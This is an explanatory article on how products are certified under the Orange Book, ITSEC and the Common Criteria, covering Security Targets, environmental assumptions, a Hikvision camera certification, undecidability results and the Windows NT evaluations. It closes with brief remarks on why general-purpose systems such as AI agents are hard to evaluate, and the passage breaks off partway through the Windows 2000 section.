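# Security evaluation criteria and systems without a fixed function or a bounded environment

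## What a security evaluation is and how the criteria developed

A security evaluation is an independent examination of an information technology product against published criteria. A laboratory studies the product and its documentation, tests it, looks for ways to break it, and reports to a government body, which may then issue a certificate. The best-known criteria are the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). Products certified under them include firewalls, operating systems, office printers and smart-card chips.

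The method suits products with a fixed function. A firewall filters network traffic, so its developer can list what it must do, and a laboratory can check the product against the list. The method suits other systems less well. An operating system runs whatever programs its owner installs, a cloud provider changes its service while customers are using it, and people use AI agents in ways that no developer listed in advance. A system of this kind, whose users choose its uses after delivery, is a general-purpose system. The significance of a certificate for such a system depends on the details of the method, most of which developed between 1983 and the late 1990s.

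### Why buyers turn to a laboratory

Security here means keeping information confidential, intact and available to the people entitled to it. Few buyers can judge whether a product does this, because the flaws that matter are usually in code they never see, and a product with a serious flaw can work normally in everyday use. *ITSEC* (1991), European governments' forerunner to the Common Criteria, says that users could trust the manufacturer's word or test the product themselves, but that many would prefer an impartial assessment. Common Criteria (2022) similarly says that many owners of valuable information lack the expertise or resources to judge a product's protections and do not want to rely only on the developer's assertions.

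In Canada, according to the Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria* page, the developer hires a laboratory accredited to ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. The national certification body supervises the work and publishes the result. Because the developer pays the laboratory that judges its product, the laboratory has some reason to be lenient, and government supervision is the main safeguard against this. ITSEC, which compares evaluators to financial auditors, also lets them work closely with the developer and use its internal records but forbids them to suggest how to design the product.

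Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member countries accept one another's certificates, so a developer need not repeat the evaluation in every market. The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, though many accept certificates without issuing any. Eighteen countries were issuing them in March 2023.

### The Orange Book

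The US Department of Defense published the first widely used criteria, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in 1983 and reissued them in 1985. People called the document the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The National Computer Security Center evaluated products, chiefly operating systems, against it. The criteria reflect throughout the department's main worry, that classified information might reach people without clearance to read it.

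The Orange Book's seven classes, in rising order, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Each class combined a set of security functions with the evidence evaluators needed before they trusted them. C2, for instance, required individual log-ins, a record of users' actions, and a set amount of testing and documentation. From B2 upwards, every access to data had to pass through a single mechanism that nobody could tamper with or bypass and was small enough for evaluators to analyse completely.

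The bundles made procurement simple, because a buyer could just ask for C2, but they also made the scale rigid. A device for encrypting network traffic had no obvious place on one built for shared military computers, and a vendor with modest functions and excellent evidence could not get credit for the evidence. The scale separated functions from confidence only at the top, where A1 requires the same functions as B3 but more confidence in them.

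### ITSEC separates functions from confidence

By 1990 several European governments had written or were writing their own criteria. Germany published a set in 1989, France was preparing its "Blue-White-Red Book", and Britain had one document for government use and proposals for another covering commercial products. Manufacturers did not want different rules in each country. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom therefore wrote a joint set, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), and issued version 1.2 in June 1991.

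Under ITSEC, the sponsor of an evaluation (usually the developer, sometimes a customer) chooses the product's security functions and its evaluation level separately. The sponsor can write the list of functions freely or take it from ten example classes. Five of those classes copy the functions of the Orange Book, and the others cover such things as cryptographic devices and networks. The evaluation levels run from E1, the lowest at which evaluators can have any useful confidence in the product, to E6. A product that fails receives E0.

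Higher ITSEC levels require more rigorous evidence, and the verbs in the criteria indicate how much is needed. To "state" something is to give the relevant facts, to "describe" it is to add its characteristics, and to "explain" it is to add reasons as well. From E4 upwards the sponsor must also supply a formal model, which is a mathematical statement of the security principles that the product enforces. A sponsor could cite a published model such as Bell–LaPadula, which captures the rules for access to classified documents.

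The intended correspondence with the Orange Book shows how the old bundles come apart:

| Orange Book class | ITSEC function class | ITSEC level |
|---|---|---|
| D | none | E0 |
| C1 | F-C1 | E1 |
| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
| B2 | F-B2 | E4 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |

The match is inexact. At C1 it holds only if the sponsor submits test documentation, which ITSEC leaves optional at E1. For the same functions at an equivalent level, ITSEC generally gives developers more freedom in architecture than TCSEC but less in how they run development.

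The levels E1 to E6 measure correctness, meaning confidence that the developer has built the functions as specified. Evaluators trace the specification through the design to the implementation. They also examine how the developer controls versions and protects its premises, and how the product is delivered to customers and starts up.

A product can pass all of this and still not protect against the main threat. For example, error-free password checks do not stop an eavesdropper on the network cable. ITSEC treats this as a matter of effectiveness. Evaluators ask whether the functions counter the threats the sponsor has named, and whether they support one another or conflict. They check that an administrator could not set the product up insecurely while believing it secure. They also rate how well its critical mechanisms resist direct attack. "Basic" means protection against accidental subversion,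 "medium" means protection against attackers with limited opportunities or resources, and "high" means that a successful attack is beyond normal practicality.

ITSEC's effectiveness requirements are the same at every level from E1 to E6, but evaluators search for weaknesses using the documents the sponsor must provide at the chosen level, so they have less to work with at E2 than at E5. They judge effectiveness only against the aims the sponsor chose to state, as they do in every later version of the method. ITSEC gives the example of covert channels, which are hidden paths by which information can leak between programs. If a system's security target contains no access-control requirements for confidentiality, a covert channel in a component is irrelevant and cannot cause a failure.

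### The Common Criteria

During the 1990s the ITSEC countries joined with the United States and Canada to merge their criteria into one set, which ISO first published as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. By 2022 government agencies from twelve countries jointly held the copyright. Like ITSEC, the standard separates functional requirements from assurance requirements. Part 2 catalogues the functional requirements, which state in standardised form what a product must do for security. Part 3 catalogues the assurance requirements, which specify how evaluators gain confidence that the product does it. A companion methodology sets out the minimum that evaluators must do.

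ITSEC's two questions remain, under slightly different names. Protections are "sufficient" if they would counter the threats when working as claimed, and "correct" if they do work as claimed.

Britain, one of the four countries that created ITSEC, stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less important to overall security, and British developers and buyers showed little demand for certification. Britain still accepts certificates from other countries.

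### An evaluation from start to finish

The developer first decides what to submit. This target of evaluation, or target, can be a whole product, part of one, or several products together, along with the guidance documents. Everything else the target's security depends on is the operational environment, which the evaluators do not examine.

Next the developer writes a Security Target, the document that defines the target, its surroundings and the claims to be checked. It first describes the security problem, which consists of the threats, any rules that the customer's organisation imposes, and the assumptions about the environment that the evaluators accept without testing. The developer then sets objectives, some for the target and some for the environment. In one Common Criteria example, the threat is that an outsider reads confidential information in transit between A and B, and the objective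 is that the target keeps everything sent between them confidential. The developer then translates this objective into functional requirements, filling in the blanks and choosing among the options that the catalogue leaves open. At least one objective must address each threat, and each objective must address some part of the security problem.

Before they reach any verdict on the product, evaluators examine the Security Target. They check the argument that its requirements are sufficient to counter the listed threats, and they can object to assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. But the Common Criteria take the security problem as given. The standard doesn't cover how the developer arrived at the list of threats, so a threat missing from the list may get no attention. The Common Criteria warn that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on how well the security problem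 is defined.

Most of the remaining work is checking correctness. The developer supplies design documents, user guides, test records and an exact list of the product's components. From the middle levels upwards, the developer also supplies the source code. Evaluators compare these with one another and with the Security Target. They may also inspect the security of the development site.

ITSEC made the sponsor responsible for testing. Evaluators audited the results and added tests where they saw a need. Only at E1 could a sponsor submit no test results, in which case the evaluators had to do the functional testing themselves. Common Criteria laboratories similarly repeat a sample of the developer's tests and devise some of their own.

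Then the evaluators attack the product, looking for weaknesses and scoring the effort each attack would need, based on factors such as the attacker's expertise, resources and available time. This score is called the attack potential. If an attacker of the strength expected in the product's environment could use a weakness to violate the security requirements, the product fails until the developer deals with it. A weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit is a "residual vulnerability", and a product can receive its certificate despite having them.

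Finally, the laboratory sends the certification body an evaluation technical report, which gives a verdict of pass or fail and the reasons for it. If the certification body accepts the verdict, it issues the certificate and publishes a certification report. A buyer who wants to know what the laboratory examined has to read the certification report and the Security Target, because the certificate has very little detail.

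### Assurance levels

Developers can choose assurance requirements one by one, but most use a predefined package. The Common Criteria define seven of these, the evaluation assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7. The official titles of the first four are "functionally tested" (EAL1), "structurally tested" (EAL2), "methodically tested and checked" (EAL3), and "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" (EAL4). The top three add semiformal and then formal methods. At EAL5 the developer describes the design in a restricted notation, and at EAL7 the developer must support the design with mathematical proof.

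A developer can also add individual requirements to a level. For example, the Swedish company Combitech lists version 25.1 of OpenText's Advanced Authentication under *Current certifications* at "EAL3 augmented with ALC_FLR.3". ALC_FLR.3 refers to the developer's procedures for handling reported flaws.

An EAL measures how deeply the evaluators examined a product, not how much the developer claimed for it. It is easy to misread as a security score. A product with few functions and generous assumptions about its environment can reach EAL4, while one that does far more in a hostile environment is evaluated only to EAL2. Buyers cannot tell which of the two is safer without reading their Security Targets.

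### Protection Profiles and exact conformance

If each developer writes its own Security Target, two certified firewalls may have been evaluated quite differently. To address this, technical communities of developers, laboratories, customers and agencies write Protection Profiles in advance. Each profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product.

The Common Criteria allow three degrees of conformance to a profile. Under demonstrable conformance, a developer may solve the profile's security problem in its own way, provided the solution is equivalent or more restrictive. Strict conformance requires the Security Target to contain everything in the profile and allows it to contain more. Under exact conformance, the Security Target may use only requirements from the profile. The CCRA introduced exact conformance for trial use in 2017 and made it part of the standard in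 2022.

The United States has gone furthest in this direction. atsec, a testing laboratory, describes exact conformance as a long-standing requirement of the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). The profiles can also specify the test activities for each function, which gives laboratories less discretion. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025), a typical example, first appeared in 2014 and reached version 2.0 in June 2025, after incorporating years of technical rulings.

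Two products certified against the same profile are much easier to compare, but the laboratory gives no verdict on a security function that the profile omits, and a product type without a profile cannot enter the scheme. NIAP tries to keep profiles from becoming trivial by requiring each to cover a product's core functionality, which it defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". This rule is sensible for a disk encryption tool but much harder to apply to a general-purpose system.

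A product can also lose its certificate because it was evaluated against the wrong profile. In September 2023, Canada withdrew the certificate it had awarded ten months earlier to a family of isolator devices made by IHSE, after a technical decision about whether the profile's use cases applied to them.

### What a certificate means

A certificate confirms that a specific version of a product with specific settings, called the evaluated configuration, met the requirements in its Security Target. The evaluators examine the product to the depth that the assurance requirements specify, and they assume that its environment behaves as the Security Target describes.

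Buyers often read more into certification than it establishes. The Cyber Centre warns that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and that it should not be the only basis for judging risk. When evaluators find no exploitable weakness, one is less likely to exist, but they have not ruled it out. If they evaluated only one component, the Common Criteria forbid presenting the result as an evaluation of the whole product. The criteria also do not cover the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms, so the national scheme must arrange that assessment separately where a product needs it.

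The certificate also does not cover later versions, including those that fix a vulnerability. In July 2026 the Cyber Centre told users of a certified Cisco router about a critical vulnerability and advised them to install a newer release, which it said was not certified.

Permission to use a product in a particular setting comes from accreditation, not from the certificate. In accreditation, a responsible official agrees to operate a particular system in its real setting and accepts the remaining risk. The official can take the evaluation into account, but must separately examine the staff, the premises and everything else the laboratory left out.

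### The edition in force

The certification schemes are not fully aligned with ISO. They work from CC:2022, which the CCRA published in November 2022, but they have been slow to stop using its predecessor, version 3.1. Common Criteria rules allowed new evaluations under version 3.1 to start until June 2024, or until the end of 2025 where a Protection Profile required exact conformance. The communities that write the profiles ran late, and Canada and Japan extended the 2025 deadline.

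CC:2022 also needed many corrections. *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), from the CCMB, the board that maintains the criteria, runs to 263 pages, and schemes must apply its latest version. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF) complained in its *Liaison Statement* (2026) that using CC:2022 and the errata together was complicated and difficult, and urged ISO to publish a revision as early as possible.

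ISO has now done so. In March 2026, the responsible working group was still waiting for final ballots so that all the parts could be published together, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026). ISO/IEC (2026) published Part 5, which contains the EALs, in April, and Parts 1, 2 and 3 and the evaluation methodology in May. This edition is the ISO standard in force and replaces the 2022 edition. The main changes ISO/IEC lists for Part 1 are revised terminology, clearer rules for some conformance claims, and corrections. The general model is the same.

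Certification schemes do not adopt the new edition automatically. In April 2026 Japan's scheme, JISEC, still listed CC:2022 as the current standard on its *CC/CEM* page, and Canada's notices up to late July 2026 do not mention a move to the new edition. For now, buyers can expect new certificates to cite CC:2022.

A larger revision may come later. The same ISO working group is studying cases, including cloud services and AI, that do not or might not fit the standard's concept of a target of evaluation, which is based on an IT product on the customer's own premises. In March 2026 the group extended the study by six months, and its options include redefining the target of evaluation.

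## Defining the target and assuming its environment

A Security Target is an argument that a product, used in a certain environment, deals with certain threats. Evaluators check most steps of the argument but not the environment, so the buyer has to compare the environment the developer describes with the one where the product will run.

### Drawing the boundary

The developer starts by deciding where the target ends. The Common Criteria leave this choice open, so a target can be a chip, an operating system, or a whole local network with its terminals and servers. Any part of the product that the developer leaves out belongs to the operational environment. If a database company submits its database without the client software that customers normally use to reach it, that software counts as part of the environment, along with the building and the staff.

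The target is further limited to particular settings. An operating system can run with few or many users, with outside connections on or off, and with hundreds of other options set in different ways. Some of these configurations would break the security requirements, so the target's guidance documents usually permit only one, or a few whose differences don't matter for security. The product's ordinary manual may permit many more.

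### From threats to requirements

After fixing the boundary, the developer describes the security problem. The Common Criteria define a threat as an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. In one example, the agent is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment, the action is remote copying, and the asset is a company's confidential files. Agents can also be computer processes, accidents, or ordinary users who make mistakes.

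The problem can also include organisational security policies, such as a government's rule that all products it uses follow the national standard for generating passwords. Finally, it includes assumptions about the environment. A developer may assume that the product will stand in a room designed to limit electromagnetic emanations, that users will not write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network.

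The objectives come next and describe the solution in ordinary language. The evaluators examine only whether the target achieves its share of them, and the Common Criteria give several reasons for this limit. The criteria are suited to assessing how developers build and produce IT, not the places where customers use it. Checking every protection could cost too much, and another evaluation may already have covered some protections.

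The developer must then explain why achieving the objectives would deal with each part of the problem. Countering a threat can mean eliminating it, making an attack sufficiently harder (for example, by requiring more expertise), or limiting the damage with frequent backups. The Common Criteria also list insurance as a way to mitigate a threat's effects.

Finally, the developer translates the target's objectives into functional requirements from the standard catalogue. The standard wording makes the claims more precise and lets buyers compare products whose developers describe their problems differently. Objectives for the environment stay in ordinary language because evaluators won't test them.

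### A conditional conclusion

The Security Target contains an argument that if the target meets its functional requirements and the environment meets its objectives, then the security problem, as the developer defined it, is solved. The evaluators check this argument and examine the product to gain confidence that it meets its functional requirements. They do not establish that the environment meets its objectives, so the conclusion still depends on that condition.

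A threat is part of S only if someone wrote it down, because the Common Criteria call the problem definition "axiomatic".

Under the Common Criteria, assumptions are "not tested in any way". Evaluators may object to unrealistic ones, but the one firm limit is that a developer can never make an assumption about the target itself, since it could then assume that its product works.

The developer chooses the boundary, however, which weakens the rule. A database company may not assume that its client software is secure if the software is part of the target, but it can leave the software out and then make that assumption. The Common Criteria require this approach when a product contains another company's component and the evidence needed to evaluate it is unavailable. The component then goes into the environment, and the Security Target must include an objective that it works as intended. A product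 built largely from such components could receive a certificate that depends heavily on parts no evaluator has examined.

### A file server on a trusted network

Suppose a company wants to keep payroll files on a file server. The server's developer has written a Security Target with two threats, one policy and one assumption:

| Part of the security problem | Objective | Who must achieve it | Functional requirements |
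|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: an employee opens a payroll file without permission | Only users with permission can open a file | The server | Log-in and access control |
| Threat: an outsider intercepts a payroll file on the network | Only the company's own computers can join the network | The company | None |
| Policy: the company must know who opened each file | Record every access | The server | Audit log |
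| Assumption: the network is trusted | Only the company's own computers can join the network | The company | None |

Every part of the problem has an objective, so the argument is complete. The laboratory tests the log-in, permissions and audit log and finds no fault, so the server gets its certificate. The server sends files across the network unencrypted, but this does not count against it because the company is responsible for keeping outsiders off the network.

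A year later, an office manager plugs in a wireless access point for visitors, and a visitor captures a payroll file on its way to an accountant's computer. The certificate still contains no error, because the server meets every requirement and would have solved the stated problem on a trusted network. In the notation above, E has become false. This does not refute the conditional, but the certificate no longer applies to this company because nobody can use the conditional to reach its conclusion.

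It also doesn't indicate how much protection remains. The company might escape harm if the visitor never listens to the network. It might also be worse off than the table suggests. A visitor who captures the accountant's password as well as the file can log in as the accountant. The server then checks the password, confirms that the accountant has permission, opens the files and records the accountant's name. All its functions work as specified, but they no longer keep out people without permission, and the audit log is wrong. Although the failed assumption concerned only the network, its failure also undid the protections that the laboratory had tested.

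### The camera on an isolated network

In September 2018, SERTIT (2018), Norway's certification authority, certified a family of network cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision at EAL2, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws. The cameras send video over a network, and administrators manage them through a web browser or other software. The Security Target placed the cameras on a local network completely isolated from other networks and the internet, and assumed that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to that network.

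Researchers have used the camera as an example of a developer choosing a convenient environment. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification practice, cites anecdotal evidence that vendors may narrow the scope of an evaluation instead of improving the product. It infers that the camera's network interface was "likely untested" because the Security Target treated the interface as trusted. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products refer to one another, cites the camera as an example of strategic scope reductions.

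The evaluators did attack the cameras over a network, so the inference about testing goes too far. According to SERTIT, the laboratory repeated 16 of the developer's 44 tests and devised seven more, which concentrated on the camera's encrypted connections, known weaknesses in its web interface, and vulnerabilities specific to network cameras. The diagram of the test network includes a machine running Kali, a version of Linux made for penetration testing. The evaluators could not exploit any of the possible weaknesses they had identified. The assumption matters because it limits which attacks count. A weakness that an attacker can use only by connecting a hostile device to the camera's network falls outside the environment for which the product was judged.

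Many owners of Hikvision cameras do not keep them on isolated networks. In September 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *RCE Vulnerability in Hikvision Cameras (CVE-2021-36260)* (2021) warned that a flaw in the cameras' web server could let a remote attacker take control of them. Security Affairs reported that the security company Cyfirma analysed a sample of about 285,000 Hikvision web servers that were exposed on the internet in July 2022. These reports show how often customers install this maker's cameras in an environment unlike the one in the Security Target. They do not show that the laboratory missed anything, because neither identifies the certified models or firmware as affected. The certificate's conclusion would not hold for any certified camera on the open internet, with or without the flaw.

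Hikvision's *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22 Security Target* (Zhu, 2026), which covers a newer family of cameras, again assumes that attackers cannot connect malicious devices to the local network. Its revision history includes comments from meetings under the EU's certification scheme. A firewall, gateway or other device separates the cameras from the internet, and neither the management interface nor the video is supposed to be reachable from outside. But the intended uses include sending audio and video through that device to clients on the internet, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

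An objective for the environment can be used to excuse a weakness in the product. After a set number of failed log-ins, seven by default, the camera blocks the account for 30 minutes, but switching the camera off and on again lifts the block. Zhu accepts this because an attacker would need physical access to the camera, and cites the objective about the trusted network as covering that case. But that objective only requires the environment to prevent attackers from intercepting traffic within the local network, and does not mention physical access. A buyer could meet it by securing the network and still leave the cameras within an attacker's reach, where the block is easy to remove.

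### Systems and products

*ITSEC* treated knowledge of the operational environment as the main security difference between a system and a product. A system is a specific installation with a particular purpose and a known operational environment, such as one hospital's patient records system. A product is a package that customers buy off the shelf and build into many different systems, so its maker cannot know the environment in advance, just as a camera maker cannot know where customers will install its cameras. *ITSEC* applied the same criteria to both, partly so that evaluators of a system could reuse results for the products inside it.

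The Security Targets differed, however. For a system, the sponsor had to write a System Security Policy, which identified the system's actual objectives and the actual threats to it. The policy covered physical, personnel and procedural measures as well as technical ones, and had to distinguish the protections the computer provided from those provided by guards, staff rules or locked doors. If the organisation had a written security policy for all its assets, the sponsor had to refer to it. Britain already required such a document for every system that processed nationally classified information.

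For a product, the sponsor wrote a Product Rationale instead. This described the intended method of use, the intended environment, the threats the sponsor assumed would exist there, and every assumption about how customers would use the product. It was meant to help prospective buyers decide whether the product would meet their needs and what else they would have to do. The buyer was responsible for making sure that the assumptions matched the real environment.

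In the terms used above, E describes a real place when the target is a system, and is a guess about many places when the target is a product. ITSEC held that a system's environment could be defined and observed "in every detail", and that the threats to it were real and could be determined. That may have been plausible for a government computer in a locked room, but it is much less plausible for a system that takes input from strangers over the internet. Even for a system, ITSEC's evaluators had to assume that staff would follow the operating procedures, because the sponsor usually could not supply evidence from actual use.

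ITSEC expected a system's future users to sponsor its evaluation and manufacturers to sponsor the evaluation of products. A system evaluation gives the customer a more useful answer, but the customer has to pay for an evaluation that nobody else can reuse. ECMA, the European computer manufacturers' association, predicted in *Secure Information Processing versus the Concept of Product Evaluation* (1993) that, because of the cost and delay, only a few organisations would consider evaluating their whole installation. Most evaluations would therefore rest on an assumed environment.

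### Where a fixed function enters

ITSEC required the sponsor of a product to name its intended method of use and relate each security function to it. The Common Criteria bring in the product's function less explicitly. To list threats, a developer must first know what there is to protect (video for a camera, salaries for a payroll system), who might want it and how they could reach it. The answers depend on what people use the product for.

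General-purpose systems can sometimes get around this. An operating system's developer does not know what users' files will contain, but can still name a threat such as one user reading another's files without permission. Similarly, ITSEC let developers with no particular market or type of user in mind adopt one of its predefined classes of functions and design their product to match it. The method can therefore work for a system with many uses, as long as the harm can be described without reference to any of them. It is harder to apply when the harm depends on the use. For example, when a program drafts and sends emails on a user's behalf, whether sending a particular file to a particular person is a leak depends on what the user wanted.

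A developer can also leave out functions that matter to the buyer. The 2026 Hikvision document lists face detection, unattended baggage detection and a mask for private areas among the cameras' features, but excludes them all from the evaluation as "only functional features". The Common Criteria allow this because the developer sets the scope. But if the privacy mask failed and the camera recorded a neighbour's window, the owner would probably consider that a security problem.

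To limit such omissions, NIAP added a rule about core functionality in February 2025 to its Policy Letter 12, first issued in 2014. Core functionality is the main purpose for which a vendor markets a product. According to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, vendors must now claim every profile, add-on module and package that applies to the core functions. If a product has wireless networking, for instance, NIAP may ask the vendor why the evaluation does not include the module for wireless clients. atsec describes the aim as closing the gap between the product the laboratory evaluates and the one the vendor advertises.

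For a product with one main purpose, the rule removes the easiest way to get a certificate that covers very little. A firewall vendor can no longer have the laboratory evaluate only the log-in screen. The rule works less well when the advertising does not single out one purpose. A phone is marketed for calls, photographs, payments, games and whatever applications its owner installs. If all of these are core functions, the evaluation could cover most of the phone and much of its application store, but if only the operating system's basic protections count, the rule adds little.

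The same difficulty would be worse for an AI agent marketed as able to do any office task. The rule takes a product's function from the vendor's marketing, but the function of a general-purpose system depends on what users do with it after buying it. A vendor could also influence the scope by changing how it describes the product. NIAP can counter this only if a profile exists for the functions it wants evaluated.

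### Networks that do not hold still

In its 1993 report, ECMA objected to evaluating products against assumed environments at all. It argued that few commercial sites, and perhaps none, used products as the laboratories had evaluated them. Customers wanted functions that the evaluated version lacked, and a database or office system serving many users might need to override the operating system's controls. Vendors also had to offer a range of settings because environments differ, and only the customer could judge the actual threats. A great deal of the money spent on product evaluations therefore went to proving conformity based on an operating environment that might "never occur outside the laboratory".

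Networks were the worst case. Orange Book evaluations left out general networking facilities, and attempts at network criteria had proved too restrictive for both vendors and customers. ECMA suspected that networks varied too much and changed too often ever to suit a "point-in-time, static evaluation".

ECMA had an interest in this argument because its members paid for the evaluations, which reportedly cost 10 to 40 per cent of a product's development budget. It recommended that vendors test their own products, with outside review optional. Its prediction was wrong if it meant that laboratories could not evaluate networking equipment, since certified firewalls and routers are now common. Its claim about networks themselves has held up better. A laboratory can fix the version and settings of a router, but it can't fix which other devices a customer will connect next month, and the exposed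 Hikvision cameras show how much a customer's setup can differ from the one assumed.

The usual answer to ECMA is that the customer can check the environment by other means. ITSEC had given the buyer this responsibility two years earlier, and the Common Criteria explain how it might work. If a certified operating system relies on its environment to let outsiders reach it only through FTP, a file transfer protocol, the customer can buy an evaluated firewall and configure it to block everything else. If the Security Target requires administrators not to act maliciously, the customer can add penalties for malicious behaviour to the administrators' contracts.

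This answer is sound but incomplete, and the firewall gives much stronger assurance than the contract. The firewall enforces the condition, and the customer can test whether it does, while the contract only makes a breach less likely. But the firewall has its own Security Target, probably with assumptions about who configures it and where it is installed, so some uncertainty remains until the customer checks that document too.

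More importantly, the customer's check also covers only one point in time. Someone who inspects a network in March won't find the wireless access point that a colleague plugs in during May. To keep relying on the certificate, the customer has to keep the network under control or monitor it continuously. A bank or a ministry can do this, and an official who accredits a system has to judge whether the customer is doing it. A shopkeeper with four cameras probably won't. A product that has to accept messages from anyone on the internet to be useful has no trusted network to check. Its developer must either treat everyone on the internet as a potential attacker and build the protections into the target, or write an assumption that is false from the start.

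### Whether the target still fits

The Common Criteria require the Security Target to set out the physical and logical scope of the target as the developer delivers it to the customer, which assumes that there is a delivery. Evaluators may examine a software target as, for example, a master copy, a downloadable file or an installed version, and in each case they know exactly what they are evaluating. A cloud service does not fit the assumption of delivery well, because the provider keeps it on its own computers and can change it at any time.

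ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the ISO working group responsible for the standard, is studying the target concept in a preliminary project called PWI 25543. The project covers cloud products, AI and soft processors. A soft processor is a processor design that the customer loads into a programmable chip, so the developer does not deliver the processor in the form that runs.

Besides redefining the target, the working group may widen the standard's definition of "IT product", which could bring more kinds of system under the standard. It has asked outside experts to contribute because the study will affect the next revision.

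A separate project, PWI 25240, began in April 2024 and covers how evaluators could apply or extend the standard for AI, including which threats and security objectives are specific to AI. It has led to a formal project, ISO/IEC 26160, on evaluating AI functionality. That wording may suit a face-recognition camera better than an agent with no fixed task, because a developer can name the camera's function.

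A new definition could settle where a cloud service or an AI system begins and ends, but developers would still have to describe its environment, which may be harder. An AI agent that reads web pages and uses other companies' software encounters much of its environment only while it is running. Its developer would have to decide which web pages and companies to assume are trustworthy, and no customer could check that assumption in advance.

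## Evaluating platforms that run arbitrary programs

Laboratories have evaluated operating systems since the 1980s, even though an operating system has no fixed use. They can do so because they ignore what the programs are for. Evaluators check that the system limits each program to the permissions of the user who started it, and that ordinary programs cannot alter the system. If a payroll clerk runs a program that miscalculates every salary or sends the salaries to a newspaper, the operating system has still done everything its certificate covers.

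### The reference monitor

The underlying idea is the reference monitor, which James P. Anderson described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program for it. A reference monitor sits between programs and everything they use. Each time a program tries to read a file or write to memory, the monitor checks whether the program has permission and allows or refuses the attempt.

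A reference monitor has to meet three conditions. Programs must be unable to reach the data without invoking it, and they must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be confident that it meets the first two conditions.

Hardware provides much of the protection. A processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they cannot directly access the disk or another program's memory. To open a file, a program has to make a system call, a request that hands control to the kernel, the fully privileged core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request and either opens the file or returns an error.

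When someone logs in to Windows NT, the system creates a token recording the person's identity and groups, and every program the person starts gets a copy. When a program tries to open a file, a part of the kernel called the Security Reference Monitor compares the token with the file's list of permissions. A word processor and a virus with the same token therefore get the same access to the file.

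### Why nobody checks every program instead

An evaluator can examine a short list of programs in advance and allow only the harmless ones to run, though this takes considerable effort. If users can install any program, no method can always determine correctly whether a program is harmless.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether a program will behave in a particular way, unless all programs behave that way or none do (Rice's theorem).

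No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send out the payroll file. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P finishes. A second program could run P sealed off from everything else and send the payroll file if and only if P finishes, so checking the second program would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

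Under the theorem, a checker can still be right about many programs. It can even avoid accepting any harmful program by rejecting every program it cannot prove harmless, but then it also rejects some harmless ones. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so someone could in principle try them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

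Even the permissions can be impossible to predict. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and a list of rights in each cell. The operating system has rules for changing the table, such as one that lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. They asked whether, starting from a given table, any series of permitted changes could put a right into a cell where it doesn't belong.

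They proved that no procedure can answer this for every set of rules. They constructed rules that make the table imitate a computer. The cells act as the computer's memory, each change to the table is one step of a calculation, and the right leaks exactly when the calculation reaches a particular end point. Anyone who could always predict the leak could therefore solve Turing's problem.

The question can still be answered for systems in which each rule makes only one change to the table, or in which nobody can create new users or files. Ordinary operating systems meet neither condition, because people create files all the time, and creating one both adds a column to the table and gives its creator rights over the file.

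A reference monitor avoids both problems because it does not predict anything. It only looks up one permission at a time, and the lookup always gives an answer. However, it cannot determine what a program will do with a file after opening it, or whether the permission should have been in the table.

### Windows NT without a network

In 1995 the National Computer Security Center gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating under the Orange Book. C2 required individual log-ins, a record of users' actions, and a way for users to control who could open their files. The system also had to clear memory and disk space before giving them to another user. Evaluators could test all of this without knowing which programs customers would run.

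The rating applied to a computer with no network connection, which excluded the main use of NT's server edition, answering requests from other computers. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (2005) recalled that a C2 compliance tool for NT 3.5 passed a computer only if NT was its sole operating system and it had neither a floppy drive nor a network connection.

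This is one person's recollection from about ten years later, but such restrictions would make sense given Anderson's first condition. Anyone who could start the computer from a floppy disk or a second operating system could read NT's files while its reference monitor was not running. NT's monitor also has no control over a file once it has left the machine over a network.

The rating was therefore accurate, but only for a computer that few businesses would have wanted. Microsoft did not obtain a C2 rating for Windows NT 4.0 with networking until December 1999, when Windows 2000 was about to replace it.

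### Windows 2000 and its cooperative users

Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria instead. It announced an EAL4 certificate in October 2002 and, according to RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), promoted it heavily. The evaluation covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch. The main requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which the US National Security Agency had written to bring the C2 requirements into the Common Criteria.

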